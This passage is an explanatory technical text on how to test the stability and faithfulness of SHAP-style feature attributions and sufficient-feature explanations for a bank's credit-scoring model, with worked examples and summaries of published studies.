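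1. Before running anything, choose a margin, which is the largest attribution the bank is willing to ignore. Suppose it is 1 point of the credit score.
2. Draw ten separate batches of fresh references.
3. Estimate the attributions in each batch, also drawing new feature sets if the program samples them.
4. For each feature, take the mean of the ten estimates. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √10.
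5. Form a 90% interval, which for ten batches is the mean plus or minus 1.83 standard errors.
6. Call the feature negligible only if the whole interval lies between −1 and 1.

A 90% interval is appropriate because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

| Feature | Mean of ten batches | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
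| age of account | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.15 to 0.55 | negligible |
| number of cards | 0.2 | 3.0 | −1.54 to 1.94 | undecided |
| postcode group | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.23 to 0.57 | negligible, though not zero |
| income | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.98 to 3.02 | not negligible |

The first two features would look the same on a chart because both have a mean of 0.2, but there is enough evidence to leave out only the first. The estimate for the number of cards needs more references, and until it has them, the bank should describe that feature's effect as unknown.

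Using more batches narrows the interval but does not remove a bias that affects every batch. An estimate with too few weighted references tends to be biased towards the population-wide value, so a hundred tiny batches could give a narrow interval around the wrong number. It is safer to use a few large batches and check that the mean hardly changes when the batch size doubles.

Rare values can also produce false certainty. If 1% of the population has defaulted and the applicant has not, ten batches of 20 people contain no defaulters 13% of the time. Every estimate for that feature is then exactly zero, and its interval has zero width. Before relying on the result, the analyst should check that the references include people who differ from the applicant on that feature.

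The margin must also suit the bandwidth. All attributions shrink as the neighbourhood narrows, so with a fixed margin of 1 point, every feature will eventually count as negligible. If the prediction gap is smaller than the margin, the test only shows that there was little to explain.

### Testing many features

With twenty features, the need for a correction depends on the claim. Suppose the bank names seventeen features in advance and claims that all of them are negligible. If the claim is false, at least one of them has an attribution outside the margin, and that feature would pass its own test at most 5% of the time. Since all seventeen must pass, the joint claim has an error rate of at most 5% without any correction.

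If the bank instead tests all twenty and lists whichever pass, the chance of at least one error grows with each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten batches, this widens the intervals from 1.83 to 3.69 standard errors on either side, so the bank would need about four times as many references in each batch to keep the intervals as narrow as before.

Individually negligible features can also matter together. Seventeen attributions of 0.9 points would each fall within a margin of 1 point but add up to 15.3 points, so the bank should also set a margin for their total. But adding up the absolute values of the estimates exaggerates that total, because noise in either direction counts as positive, and this can make a sparse explanation look less sparse. If all seventeen true attributions were zero and each estimate had a standard error of 0.5 points, the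 absolute values would add up to 6.8 points on average.

### Whether the top features stay on top

A customer who gets a short list never sees the intervals, so it matters whether another run would produce the same list. A simple way to compare two lists is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the share of all listed features that appear on both. If two lists of three share two features, the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* finds that the ordinary distance between two attribution vectors can be small even when the top features change, and that the lists can change even when the model is very confident.

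Removing the randomness is one way to get the same list every time. ST-SHAP, proposed by Kelodjou and colleagues, fills the layers in order for as long as the budget allows. In their example with 15 features and 1,200 sets, it evaluates all 910 sets of layer 3 and draws only 50 at random, from layer 4. With a budget of exactly 240, it completes layers 1 and 2, so it always gives the same answer for the same references.

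A repeatable answer may still be wrong. Leaving out the same feature sets every time produces the same error every time, so rerunning the program cannot reveal it. Similarly, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that summarising the references by K-Means clustering reduces the variation between runs, but the attributions can diverge sharply from those based on the full training data.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) keeps the random sampling and tests whether the ranking could be due to chance. To verify a top-three set, with the size fixed in advance, the method compares each of the three features with every feature outside the set. Every comparison must be significant, so no correction for multiple comparisons is needed. Usually the closest competitor is the next feature down, and a comparison then means dividing the difference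 between the two estimates by its standard error and checking whether the result exceeds 1.96 (for a 5% error rate). If the third and fourth features have attributions of 3.0 and 2.4, with standard errors of 0.2 each, the ratio is 2.1 and the difference is significant. With standard errors of 0.3 each, the ratio is 1.4 and the order could be due to chance.

The test was tried on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 cases from each and 50 runs per case. The error rates stayed within the chosen limits. But on the German credit data, the test could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases at a 5% error rate. At 20%, it typically verified the top two.

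An analyst who keeps adding samples until the ranking becomes significant will get too many false positives, because each look at the data is another chance of error. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test that remains valid however often the analyst looks. StableSHAP discards the samples for the two features in dispute and draws new ones, estimating how many it needs from

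n = (1.96 / difference)² × (variance of feature i + variance of feature j)

where the variances are those of a single sample. If the difference is 0.5 and both variances are 16, this gives about 490 samples per feature. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

No number of samples can separate features that are truly tied, such as the two with 3.75 each in the population-wide version of the running example. *SHAP@k* (2023) uses a "probably approximately correct" criterion, which allows the list to include a feature that is close enough to the true top k. The bank could also report the tie and list four features instead of three.

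Goldwasser and Hooker assume in their tests that the estimates are unbiased, normally distributed and independent, with known variances, but they found that the mild correlation in KernelSHAP's estimates did no harm. The tests are harder to justify for neighbourhood values with a small effective sample size, because these values are biased and all depend on the same few references. Comparing two features within each batch and then averaging the differences at least accounts for the shared references.

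### A hypothesis test for one feature

Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, ask whether a large or small Shapley value has a statistical meaning. Their test concerns one feature j and one set C of other features. The null hypothesis is that keeping j as well as C leaves the distribution of the model's output unchanged. The test works as follows:

1. Keep the features in C and feature j at their actual values, draw replacements for the rest, and run the model. Call the output t.
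2. Keep only the features in C, draw replacements for everything else, and run the model. Repeat this K times.
3. Count how many of the K outputs are at least as large as t, add 1, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

If the null hypothesis is true, t is another draw from the same distribution as the K outputs. A p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5% of the time. The test is one-sided, so a feature that strongly lowers the output gets a large p-value. To detect such a feature, the analyst has to run the test on 1 minus the output.

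The earlier lender requires collateral and no fraud flag. Suppose each condition is true for half the population, and we test collateral for an approved applicant. If no other feature is kept, t is 0 half the time, and the p-value is 1. The other half of the time, t is 1 and about a quarter of the K outputs match it, so the p-value is about 0.25. The average is about 0.625. If the clean fraud record is kept, t is always 1 and about half of the K outputs match it, so the p-value is about 0.5. The null hypothesis is false in both cases, but the test has almost no chance of rejecting it.

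The main theorem links these p-values to the terms of the Shapley formula for a model with outputs between 0 and 1, when the test uses a single output per draw. If γ is the mean change in the output when j joins C, the expected p-value is at most 1 − γK/(K + 1). In the example, the two values of γ are 0.25 and 0.5, so the upper bounds approach 0.75 and 0.5 as K grows. If γ is negative, the expected p-value is at least (1 + Kγ²)/(K + 1).

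A Shapley value φ averages γ over all sets, and Teneggi and colleagues average the p-values in the same way. Twice that average is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that j makes no difference to any set, and its expected value is at most 2(1 − φK/(K + 1)). This upper bound is 0.05 or less only if φ is at least 0.975. Collateral has a Shapley value of 0.375, which gives an upper bound of 1.25 and so no information. In an introductory example, Teneggi and colleagues ask which features a doctor should report for a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. All four values are below 0.975, so their theorem does not justify reporting any of these features.

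An experiment with blood smears shows the same limitation. When one quarter of an image contained an infected cell, that quarter had a Shapley value near 1 and all eight of its p-values were near zero. When two quarters contained infected cells, each had a value of about 0.5. This was too small to reject the overall hypothesis using the theorem, although half of the individual tests rejected their own hypotheses.

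The theorem is even less useful for showing that a feature does not matter. Teneggi and colleagues call small contributions "noninformative" because they are compatible with both small and large p-values. If the test compares averages of outputs instead of single outputs, any positive γ gives the smallest possible p-value once enough outputs are averaged. A significant result can therefore reflect an effect too small to matter to the bank, and ruling that out requires a margin.

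Teneggi and colleagues define the test with conditional replacement, but their proofs don't depend on this choice. The same limits hold for marginal replacement, or for references drawn in proportion to their neighbourhood weights, as long as the draws are independent and the Shapley value uses the same replacement. The choice does change what the null hypothesis means. With conditional replacement, the test can reject the null hypothesis for a feature that the model doesn't use, because that feature is correlated with one it does use.

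## Testing the explanation by changing the inputs

More references make an attribution more precise, but an explanation the bank bases on it can still be false. If the bank writes that three features explain a score, it can test that claim by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the model.

### A test protocol

Suppose the explanation names three of the model's twenty features: income, debt and length of employment.

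1. Write the claim in a form that could turn out false. For example: "If these three features keep their values, the score stays within 2 points for at least 95% of the replacements of the other seventeen."
2. Fix the range of replacement values before running any test. The values could come from the whole population, from similar applicants, or from changes that this applicant could realistically make. Draw new references instead of reusing the ones that produced the attributions.
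3. Replace the three named features together, taking all three values from one reference at a time, and keep the other seventeen. Record how the score changes.
4. Keep the three named features and replace the other seventeen in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random sets of three features.
6. Report the mean change, the mean absolute change and the share of scores within the tolerance, for the named set and for the random sets.

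A large change in the score in step 3 shows that it depends on the named features, and a small change in step 4 shows that those features are enough to keep it about the same. The bank needs both results to say that these features, and not the others, account for the score.

The random sets are necessary because the size of a set affects the result. Replacing seventeen features usually changes a score more than replacing three, whichever three the explanation names. With 100 references and 99 random sets, step 5 takes about 20,000 model runs. A random set would beat 99 others only 1% of the time, so beating all 99 is a good result for the named set. But this is easy if the model barely uses most of its features, so it is worth also swapping one named feature for the best feature that the explanation left out.

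An analyst must choose the range before testing the claim, because trying several ranges will probably turn up one in which the claim is true. In the running example, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2, the prediction is 8 and the neighbourhood explanation includes only feature 2.

| Source of the replacement values | Change x₂, keep x₁ | Keep x₂, change x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| similar cases (bandwidth 0.5) | mean output 6.54, mean absolute change 2.3 | output stays at 8 |
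| whole population | mean output 2, mean absolute change 6.3 | output is 8 or −4 equally often, mean absolute change 6 |

Among similar cases, feature 2 passes both tests. Changing it changes the output, and keeping it fixed keeps the output at 8, because almost no neighbour is on the other side of the switch. Over the population, feature 2 passes the first test but fails the second, so the claim that it alone accounts for the prediction is true only locally.

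The only other one-feature set is feature 1. The mean output over the population is 2 whether we change feature 1 or keep it and change feature 2. The mean outputs therefore give no reason to name one feature rather than the other, which agrees with the even split of the population-wide attributions.

### The usual scores and the claims they test

Researchers have built many scores from these two operations. In the table, R is the set of named features, φ(j) is the attribution of feature j, and v is the value function from before, so v(all) is the prediction. "Top k" means the k features with the largest attributions. When the decision is a refusal, the output should be the probability of refusal, so that a higher output always means more support for the decision.

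| Score | Formula | Better | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| comprehensiveness | v(all) − v(all except R) | high | the prediction depends on the named features |
| sufficiency | v(all) − v(R) | low | the named features alone support the prediction |
| deletion area | average over k of v(all except the top k) | low | removing features in order of attribution quickly lowers the output |
| insertion area | average over k of v(top k) | high | restoring features in that order quickly recovers the output |
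| infidelity | average over sets S of [ Σ φ(j) − (f(x) − f(x with S replaced)) ]², where the sum runs over S | low | the attributions predict the size of the change |
| faithfulness correlation | correlation, over sets S of one size, between Σ φ(j) and f(x) − f(x with S replaced) | high | the change rises and falls with the attributions |

The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score means the features are more sufficient. If removed features are replaced in the same way for both measures, the comprehensiveness of a set equals the sufficiency score of all the other features, because removing the set is the same as keeping only the others.

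Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use mean outputs, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. In the earlier model, 3x₁ + x₂² at (0, 1), feature 2 gets all the credit. If we keep x₂ and replace x₁ with values from similar cases, the mean output equals the prediction, 1, so feature 2 gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0. But at a bandwidth of 0.5, the individual outputs differ from 1 by 0.8 on average.

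Two scores by Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by averaging absolute changes in the prediction. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) measures the change when the top-ranked features are perturbed, and should be large. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) measures the change when all the others are perturbed, and should be small. Neither gap is the quantity that the attributions add up to. PGU is the closer match to the bank's claim, because a claim about holding the score should apply to individual applicants, not just to their average.

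The original formula for infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature, so it suits attributions that work like slopes. A Shapley value is already in units of the output, so the formula in the table adds up the attributions of the replaced features instead. Even then, a correct Shapley explanation can have high infidelity. In the running example at (2, 2), with the single reference (−1, 1), the attributions are 7.5 and 1.5. Replacing x₁ alone lowers the output by 12, replacing x₂ alone lowers it by 6, and replacing both lowers it by 9. The attributions match the last change exactly but underestimate each of the others by 4.5, so the average squared error over the three changes is 13.5.

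No pair of attributions could predict all three changes, because the two features interact. The pair (9, 3) has the smallest average squared error, 9, but it adds up to 12 instead of 9. High infidelity may therefore mean that the software computed the attributions incorrectly, or that one number per feature cannot describe this model.

When every set S has the same size, faithfulness correlation can't show whether the small attributions in a sparse explanation are close to zero. Adding the same amount to every attribution raises every sum equally and leaves the correlation unchanged. The attributions (5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and (15, 13, 11, 10.5, 10.5) therefore get identical scores, though the effective number of features is 3.4 in the first list and 4.9 in the second. A high correlation supports only the relative order and spacing of the attributions.

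The areas under the deletion and insertion curves depend on the whole ranking, so an explanation can score badly because it misorders features 12 and 13, which the customer never sees. For a list of three features, stopping the curve after three steps makes more sense.

### Why the scores disagree

The same explanation can do best on one score and worst on another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, using a model with four on/off features. The output is 20 with all four features on, and 0 with none or only one on. Switching off just one of the four lowers the output from 20 by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attribution vectors and take the two features with the largest attributions in each as its named pair.

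| Attributions | Named pair | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first vector has zero infidelity because the test switches off only one feature at a time, and the attributions match those changes exactly. But the same vector has the worst sufficiency score, because keeping only features 1 and 2 gives an output of just 1. Keeping only features 2 and 3 preserves the most output, 7 points, while switching off features 3 and 4 loses the most, 19 points. The scores differ because each correctly measures the effect of a different operation.

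The pair with the best score can also fail the test. Here, the pair with the best sufficiency score still loses 13 of the 20 points, and no bank would say that it holds the prediction. The protocol therefore requires a tolerance.

The example is contrived, but the lender who requires collateral and no fraud flag is a more ordinary one. If an applicant has no collateral and a fraud flag, either feature alone guarantees refusal, so each has a perfect sufficiency score but a comprehensiveness of zero.

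Deletion and insertion scores can also rank formulations differently in practice. In the audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the Shapley formulation with a baseline of zero had the best deletion score, 0.11, where lower is better. Filtered Conditional, the sparsest formulation, had the best insertion score, 0.95, where higher is better, but came sixth of eight on deletion with 0.18. The deletion scores are weak evidence of a real difference, because all eight averages lie between 0.11 and 0.20 and most have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Filtered Conditional's lead on insertion is clearer, since six of the other seven formulations scored between 0.75 and 0.83.

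Those two scores follow the model's uncertainty (the entropy of its predicted probabilities) instead of its output. They could therefore miss a reversed decision, because a model whose predicted probability of approval falls from 90% to 10% is as uncertain as before. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using such scores to debug explanations, not as evidence that people will understand them.

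Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for disagreement. People might disagree about what faithfulness is, for instance whether an explanation must match the model's internal computation or only its behaviour. They might agree on that but test different claims, or test the same claim with different degrees of error. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight scores in a common form and conclude that the second reason fits best. The scores differ in which inputs they compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour and how they combine the results.

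Averaging several scores makes sense if they are noisy measurements of one quantity, but not if they test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing a score according to the form of the explanation, the rules it must follow and the purpose it serves, and apply this to credit refusals. They leave open whether the choice of replacement values is part of the claim or only part of the measurement. For a local explanation it seems to be part of the claim, because two ranges give opposite verdicts in the running example.

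For the bank's possible claims, the choice is fairly simple:

| What the bank wants to say | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| "Your score depends on these features." | comprehensiveness or PGI, compared with random sets |
| "These features settle your score." | share of outputs within the tolerance, or PGU |
| "The other features hardly matter." | PGU, changing the other features together as well as separately |
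| "This feature lowered your score by 5 points." | infidelity, over the kinds of change that the reader will imagine |

### Testing an attribution with its own replacements

Every attribution and every test requires replacement values. If an analyst uses the same replacement method for both, the test favors that attribution over attributions that use a different method.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested how well different attributions predict a model's output when some feature values are replaced. They started from the mean prediction over the references, added the attributions of the features that kept their values, and compared the total with the output of an XGBoost model. They weighted the references by closeness to the case and averaged the squared errors over 400 runs on each of four datasets. In small neighbourhoods, attributions computed with a small bandwidth predicted the outputs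 significantly better than those computed with a large bandwidth. The difference was greater for datasets with fewer features, and the researchers explain this by the difficulty of measuring distance in high dimensions.

This result is almost inevitable. KernelSHAP computes its attributions by minimising this kind of squared error, and the neighbourhood version does so over references weighted by closeness. The test measures the error with the same kind of weights.

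In the running example at (2, 2), each explanation is more accurate when the replacement values come from its own reference data. Suppose we keep x₂ and replace x₁. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the neighbourhood explanation starts at 6.54 and adds 1.46, so it predicts 8. The population-wide explanation starts at 0.5 and adds 3.75, so it predicts 4.25. If the replacements come from similar cases, the output is 8, exactly as the neighbourhood explanation predicts. If they come from the population, the mean output is 2, which is closer to the population-wide explanation's prediction.

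The test is still useful for finding software bugs, because an explanation that scored worse than the other on its own references would almost certainly be the result of one. It also shows that a population-wide explanation describes the neighbourhood poorly, but it doesn't show that either method is better in general.

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, provide another example. They rank features by absolute attribution, keep the top k at their actual values, and measure how far the expected prediction is from the real one. They add up these errors over k:

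AUP = Σ | f(x) − E[ f(X) given the values of the top k features ] |

A lower total is better. Both the test and the attributions that they study use conditional replacement.

Even with this advantage, the Shapley ranking is not always the best one. In one of Kwon and Zou's settings, the output is 1.5x₁ + x₂ and the two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6. For a case at (1, −2), the prediction is −0.5 and the conditional Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, so feature 2 ranks first because its value is larger in absolute terms. But knowing only x₁ gives an expected prediction of 2.1, which is off by 2.6, while knowing only x₂ gives −3.8, which is off by 3.3, so feature 1 recovers the prediction better. Kwon and Zou find that such cases become more common as the correlation rises. They attribute the problem to the Shapley formula's equal weighting of small and large sets, and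 propose learning the weights from the data.

More seriously, a feature can pass a conditional test even if the model never uses it. In the earlier model, which outputs y² and ignores x, keeping only x = 5 recovers the rare case's prediction perfectly in this test. If we draw y from the whole population instead, keeping x does not help recover the prediction.

The attribution and the test can use the same range if the claim is about that range. If the bank says that a feature explains the difference from similar applicants, it should test the claim on similar applicants. The circularity matters when someone uses the result to argue that one method is more faithful than another. That comparison should test both methods on the same range, chosen to match the claim that readers will take from it. It also helps to measure something that the attribution method didn't optimise, such as the share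 of individual outputs within a tolerance.

### Removing features, with and without retraining

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also tested whether removing highly attributed features damages a model's performance. They replaced these features with either a local or a global mean, then measured the absolute change in accuracy for the Adult income data and in R² (the share of variance explained) for the bicycle and Boston housing data. A larger change is stronger evidence for the attributions.

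| Data and replacement value | SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP | Smoothed SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, local mean | 0.276 | 0.364 | 0.233 |
| Adult, global mean | 0.098 | 0.271 | 0.280 |
| Bicycles, local mean | 0.232 | 0.259 | 0.391 |
| Bicycles, global mean | 0.189 | 0.312 | 0.306 |
| Boston, local mean | 0.349 | 0.389 | 0.177 |
| Boston, global mean | 0.154 | 0.320 | 0.399 |

Neighbourhood SHAP produces a larger change than population-wide SHAP in all six comparisons, which is the best evidence in the paper that its rankings find features the models rely on. However, Smoothed SHAP produces the largest change in three of them. The supplement gives neither standard errors for these figures nor the number of features replaced, so it is hard to judge how reliable the differences are.

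Accuracy is also an indirect measure of what a model does. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 people correctly, and replacing the top features reverses all 100 predictions. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 20%, although every prediction changed. When a prediction is wrong, removing the features responsible for the error improves accuracy. Comparing the new outputs with the old ones would have been a more direct test.

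In a third test, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues took 100 images of a handwritten 8, blanked the pixels whose attributions counted against an 8, and measured the change in the network's log odds for a 3. The change was larger with the neighbourhood attributions than with ordinary ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had also chosen the neighbourhood bandwidth from several candidates on a separate set of images, while the ordinary method had no bandwidth to adjust. The test therefore provides little evidence that the sparser attributions are more faithful.

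All these tests can produce unrealistic inputs. If changing an applicant's age creates an impossible combination of features, the score may fall because the model relies on age, or because the input is unlike its training data and the model responds unpredictably. The test cannot distinguish these causes. Replacing a feature with its mean has the same weakness, since it can give a yes-or-no fraud flag a value of 0.5. Blanking a region of a digit may also produce an image unlike any in the training data.

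The supplement labels the removal results "ROAR", short for "remove and retrain", a 2019 procedure by Hooker and colleagues. The procedure removes the highly ranked features from both the training and test data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much performance falls. Because the new model has seen the replacement values during training, a fall in performance is less likely to be caused by unfamiliar inputs. But the supplement describes no retraining, so its figures apply to the original models, and unfamiliar inputs may account for some of the fall in performance.

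Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose the data contain two identical income columns and the bank's model uses only the first. A correct explanation names the first column, and replacing that column's values changes the existing model's score. If the bank removes the column and trains again, the new model will use the second copy and perform just as well, so the test would suggest that the first column didn't matter. ROAR measures whether the removed features contain information that the remaining ones lack. This is useful to know about the data, but it doesn't show which features the original model used to score the applicant.

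Removing different features for different people creates another problem. If the explanation tends to include income for refused applicants and savings for approved ones, a missing income value means that the original model probably refused the applicant. The new model can learn this pattern and perform well without the removed values. In any case, the result is an average over a whole dataset, so it cannot confirm the explanation of one score.

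Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison for the related reason that it changes the model instead of only comparing its outputs. For an individual explanation, it seems better to keep the model fixed and use replacement values that are as realistic as the claim allows. The analyst can then repeat the test using only the composites that satisfy known constraints, such as employment starting after childhood. If the result changes a lot, the unrealistic inputs probably caused part of the original result.

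### Metamorphic tests

Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output but do know how the output should change when the input changes. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) applied this method to SHAP and LIME in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine quality, and kept the models whose error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wines. A group of similarly accurate models like this is called a Rashomon set.

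They then shifted single features by a fixed amount for 50 test cases and counted how often five expected relations failed.

| Expected relation | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wines | LIME, wines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
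| Two models with different top features each respond more to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |
| Shifting a low-ranked feature leaves the prediction and the explanation nearly unchanged | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features move the prediction in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The fourth relation matters most for a sparse explanation. About three in ten of the features the explanations treated as irrelevant still affected the prediction or the explanation by more than the tolerance. Random attributions failed this test every time, but that is a weak comparison because, if they are redrawn after each shift, the explanation always changes, even if the prediction doesn't.

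The first relation compares only the top and bottom of the ranking. Across all features, the rank correlation between attributions and changes in the prediction was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the house data, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on the wine data. Random attributions had a correlation of about zero, so the SHAP and LIME attributions contain information about sensitivity, though not much for the wines, whose eleven chemical measurements are correlated.

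However, a correct Shapley explanation can fail some of these tests. Suppose a model outputs x₁ + 2x₂, both features are independent standard normal variables, and the case is at (2, 0.5). The marginal Shapley values are exactly 2 and 1. Feature 1 has the larger value because it is further from its average, but shifting feature 2 changes the output twice as much as shifting feature 1 by the same amount. The explanation therefore breaks the first and the last relation even though its values are correct, because a Shapley value measures the effect of a feature's difference from the references, while a fixed shift measures the model's slope.

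This difference and genuine errors both raise the failure rates, and the study does not show how much each contributes. Spieker and colleagues caution that a failure doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method is at fault. They also note that their results depend on the size of the shift, that shifted inputs may be unrealistic, and that 50 cases is a small sample. An analyst could adapt the tests by replacing each feature with values from the references instead of shifting it. A failure would then be stronger evidence against the attribution.

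Of these tests, only the comparison between models can show whether a difference in explanations matches a difference in sensitivity. Only 10% to 12% of model pairs disagreed about the top feature under SHAP, and 3% or fewer did under LIME. Most of the pairs that disagreed did not show the matching difference in sensitivity. If the bank replaces its model with an equally accurate one and the named features change, it should therefore test both models before telling anyone that the new one uses different reasons. Spieker and colleagues point out that LIME may be hiding real differences between models, so its near-perfect agreement is not necessarily a strength.

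### Planted features

With a planted feature, the tester knows in advance which features the model uses, as with the diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten features. In the COMPAS experiment, where race was the planted feature, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report that both SHAP and the neighbourhood version credited only race when the model was not designed to deceive them. However, the attack by Slack and colleagues shows that a method that passes this test can still fail on a model designed to deceive it.

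Many benchmarks plant a feature in artificial data and then train a model on the data. If the explanation misses the feature, the model may have failed to learn it, and the explanation may be right. The bank can avoid this ambiguity by planting features in the model's output instead:

1. Add a column z to the data, with a random 0 or 1 for each person, and set it to 1 for the applicant.
2. Write a small program that runs the bank's model and adds 10 points whenever z is 1.
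3. Add several more columns of random numbers that the program ignores.
4. Explain the program's output with the same software and settings that the bank normally uses.

With population-wide references, the correct attribution for z is 10 × ½ = 5 points. The ignored columns should get zero, and the original features' attributions should stay the same. If the ignored columns get 0.3 points on average, attributions of that size for real features may also be noise. If z gets exactly zero, KernelSHAP's ten-feature limit is a likely cause. To test interactions as well, the program can add 10 points only when two planted columns are both 1. Each of the two should then get 3.75 points.

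With neighbourhood references, the correct answer is different. If z counts as a categorical feature and the bandwidth is 0.5, z should get only 0.18 points, like home ownership in the earlier example. A short list would leave z out, even though the program uses it and it is worth 10 points. A benchmark that only checks whether the planted feature is near the top would count this as a failure of the method, while one that calculates the correct value for the chosen references would count it as a success.

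Planting features tests the software and its settings, not the explanation of a particular score. A program that recovers a simple 10-point effect might still miss a complicated pattern in the bank's own model, where nobody knows the right answer.

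## Testing whether the named features fix the decision

The test protocol starts from a given list of features and measures how much the score still varies when those features are fixed. Other methods first set a standard, such as "the decision never changes", and then search for a small set of features that meets it. Such a set directly justifies telling an applicant that "these features settle your application", which a ranking of attributions does not.

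### Sets that guarantee the decision

An abductive explanation is a set of features that, kept at their actual values, guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. It must also be minimal, so letting any one of its features vary breaks the guarantee. When the output is a numerical score, the set guarantees that the score stays within a chosen tolerance.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a logical rule with three yes-or-no features, which we can read as a lending policy. The lender approves existing customers if their credit record is good, and new customers if they have collateral. Applicant A is an existing customer with a good record and collateral, so the lender approves. Applicant B differs only in having a poor record, so the lender refuses. Suppose all eight combinations of features are equally common.

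| Features that keep their values | Approval rate, A's values | Approval rate, B's values |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| customer status | 50% | 50% |
| record | 75% | 25% |
| collateral | 75% | 75% |
| status and record | 100% | 0% |
| status and collateral | 50% | 50% |
| record and collateral | 100% | 50% |
| all three | 100% | 0% |

A's approval has two abductive explanations, status with record and record with collateral. B's refusal has only one, status with record.

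A search for an abductive explanation starts with every feature held and releases them one at a time. After each release, it checks whether any values of the released features would change the decision and, if so, holds the latest feature again. One pass is enough because holding more features can never break a guarantee, so the bank's twenty-feature model needs only twenty checks. The result depends on the order: for A, releasing status first leaves record and collateral, while releasing collateral first leaves status and record. No feature in the final set can be released without losing the guarantee, but a different order might have found a smaller set.

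How long a check takes depends on the model. For a decision tree, the program looks at every leaf with a different decision and tests whether an applicant with the held values could still reach it. Random forests and neural networks are much harder to check. Analysts translate the model into logical constraints and use a solver to search for an input that keeps the held values but gets a different decision. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the set passes. Exact Shapley values can also be hard to compute. Marzouk and colleagues show that marginal Shapley values are quick to compute for single trees and for tree ensembles that predict a number, but intractable for ensembles that vote on a class and for neural networks.

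The guarantee covers every combination of values, including impossible ones. Even if the model would reverse its decision only for a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment, the set must include enough features to rule that person out. Abductive explanations of complicated models can therefore become too long to be useful. Adding known constraints to the check avoids some of this extra length.

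*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a faster version that checks only a fixed sample of inputs, such as the training data. A set of features can pass this check by accident. If nobody else in the data shares the applicant's income of exactly 50,000, no case can contradict the claim that income alone settles the decision. Composites avoid this problem because they copy the applicant's own values.

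### Allowing a few exceptions

A set of features is probabilistically sufficient if fixing their values keeps the decision the same in at least a stated share of cases, such as 95%, when the other features vary over a stated range. When the decision is an approval, the share of cases in which it stays the same is the approval rate in the table.

Allowing exceptions makes the search harder, because holding another feature fixed can now lower the share of cases that keep the decision. Holding collateral alone keeps A's approval 75% of the time, but holding collateral and status keeps it only 50%, because existing customers need a good record. With a target of 70%, collateral alone meets the target, adding status misses it, and adding the record as well meets it again. A search that releases one feature at a time can therefore miss a small set that meets the target.

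Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published two years after LIME, searches in the other direction. It starts with an empty rule and adds conditions to build one such as "income above 30,000 and no fraud flag". A rule's precision is the probability that the model makes the same decision for a randomly altered input that satisfies the rule. In each round, Anchors tries adding each possible condition and keeps the most precise candidates. It uses most of its model runs on candidates whose estimated precisions are close, and stops when a rule reaches the target precision with high confidence. If several rules do, it chooses the one that applies to the most inputs.

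With twenty possible conditions, a search that keeps one candidate per round checks 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 candidates to build a three-condition rule. Checking every rule with up to three conditions would mean checking 1,350. The shorter search can miss a pair of conditions that are useful only together.

An analyst can also check a set's precision without special software. If all of 59 random replacements keep the decision, the bank can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such replacements would. If one fails, the bank needs 93 draws in total to reach the same conclusion, and if two fail, it needs 124. But this calculation assumes that the analyst chose the set before drawing the sample. Suppose 57 candidates all have a precision just under 95%. Each passes the 59-draw test about 5% of the time, so if the draws are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%. The analyst therefore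 needs to test the final set on a sample that was not used in the search.

### Repairing a list of top Shapley features

An analyst who already has Shapley values can use them to start the search:

1. Fix the range of replacement values, the tolerance and the target share.
2. Hold the top few features and estimate how often the decision survives.
3. If the share is too low, add the feature with the next-largest absolute attribution and repeat.
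4. Once the set passes, try dropping each feature in turn, and leave it out if the set still passes.
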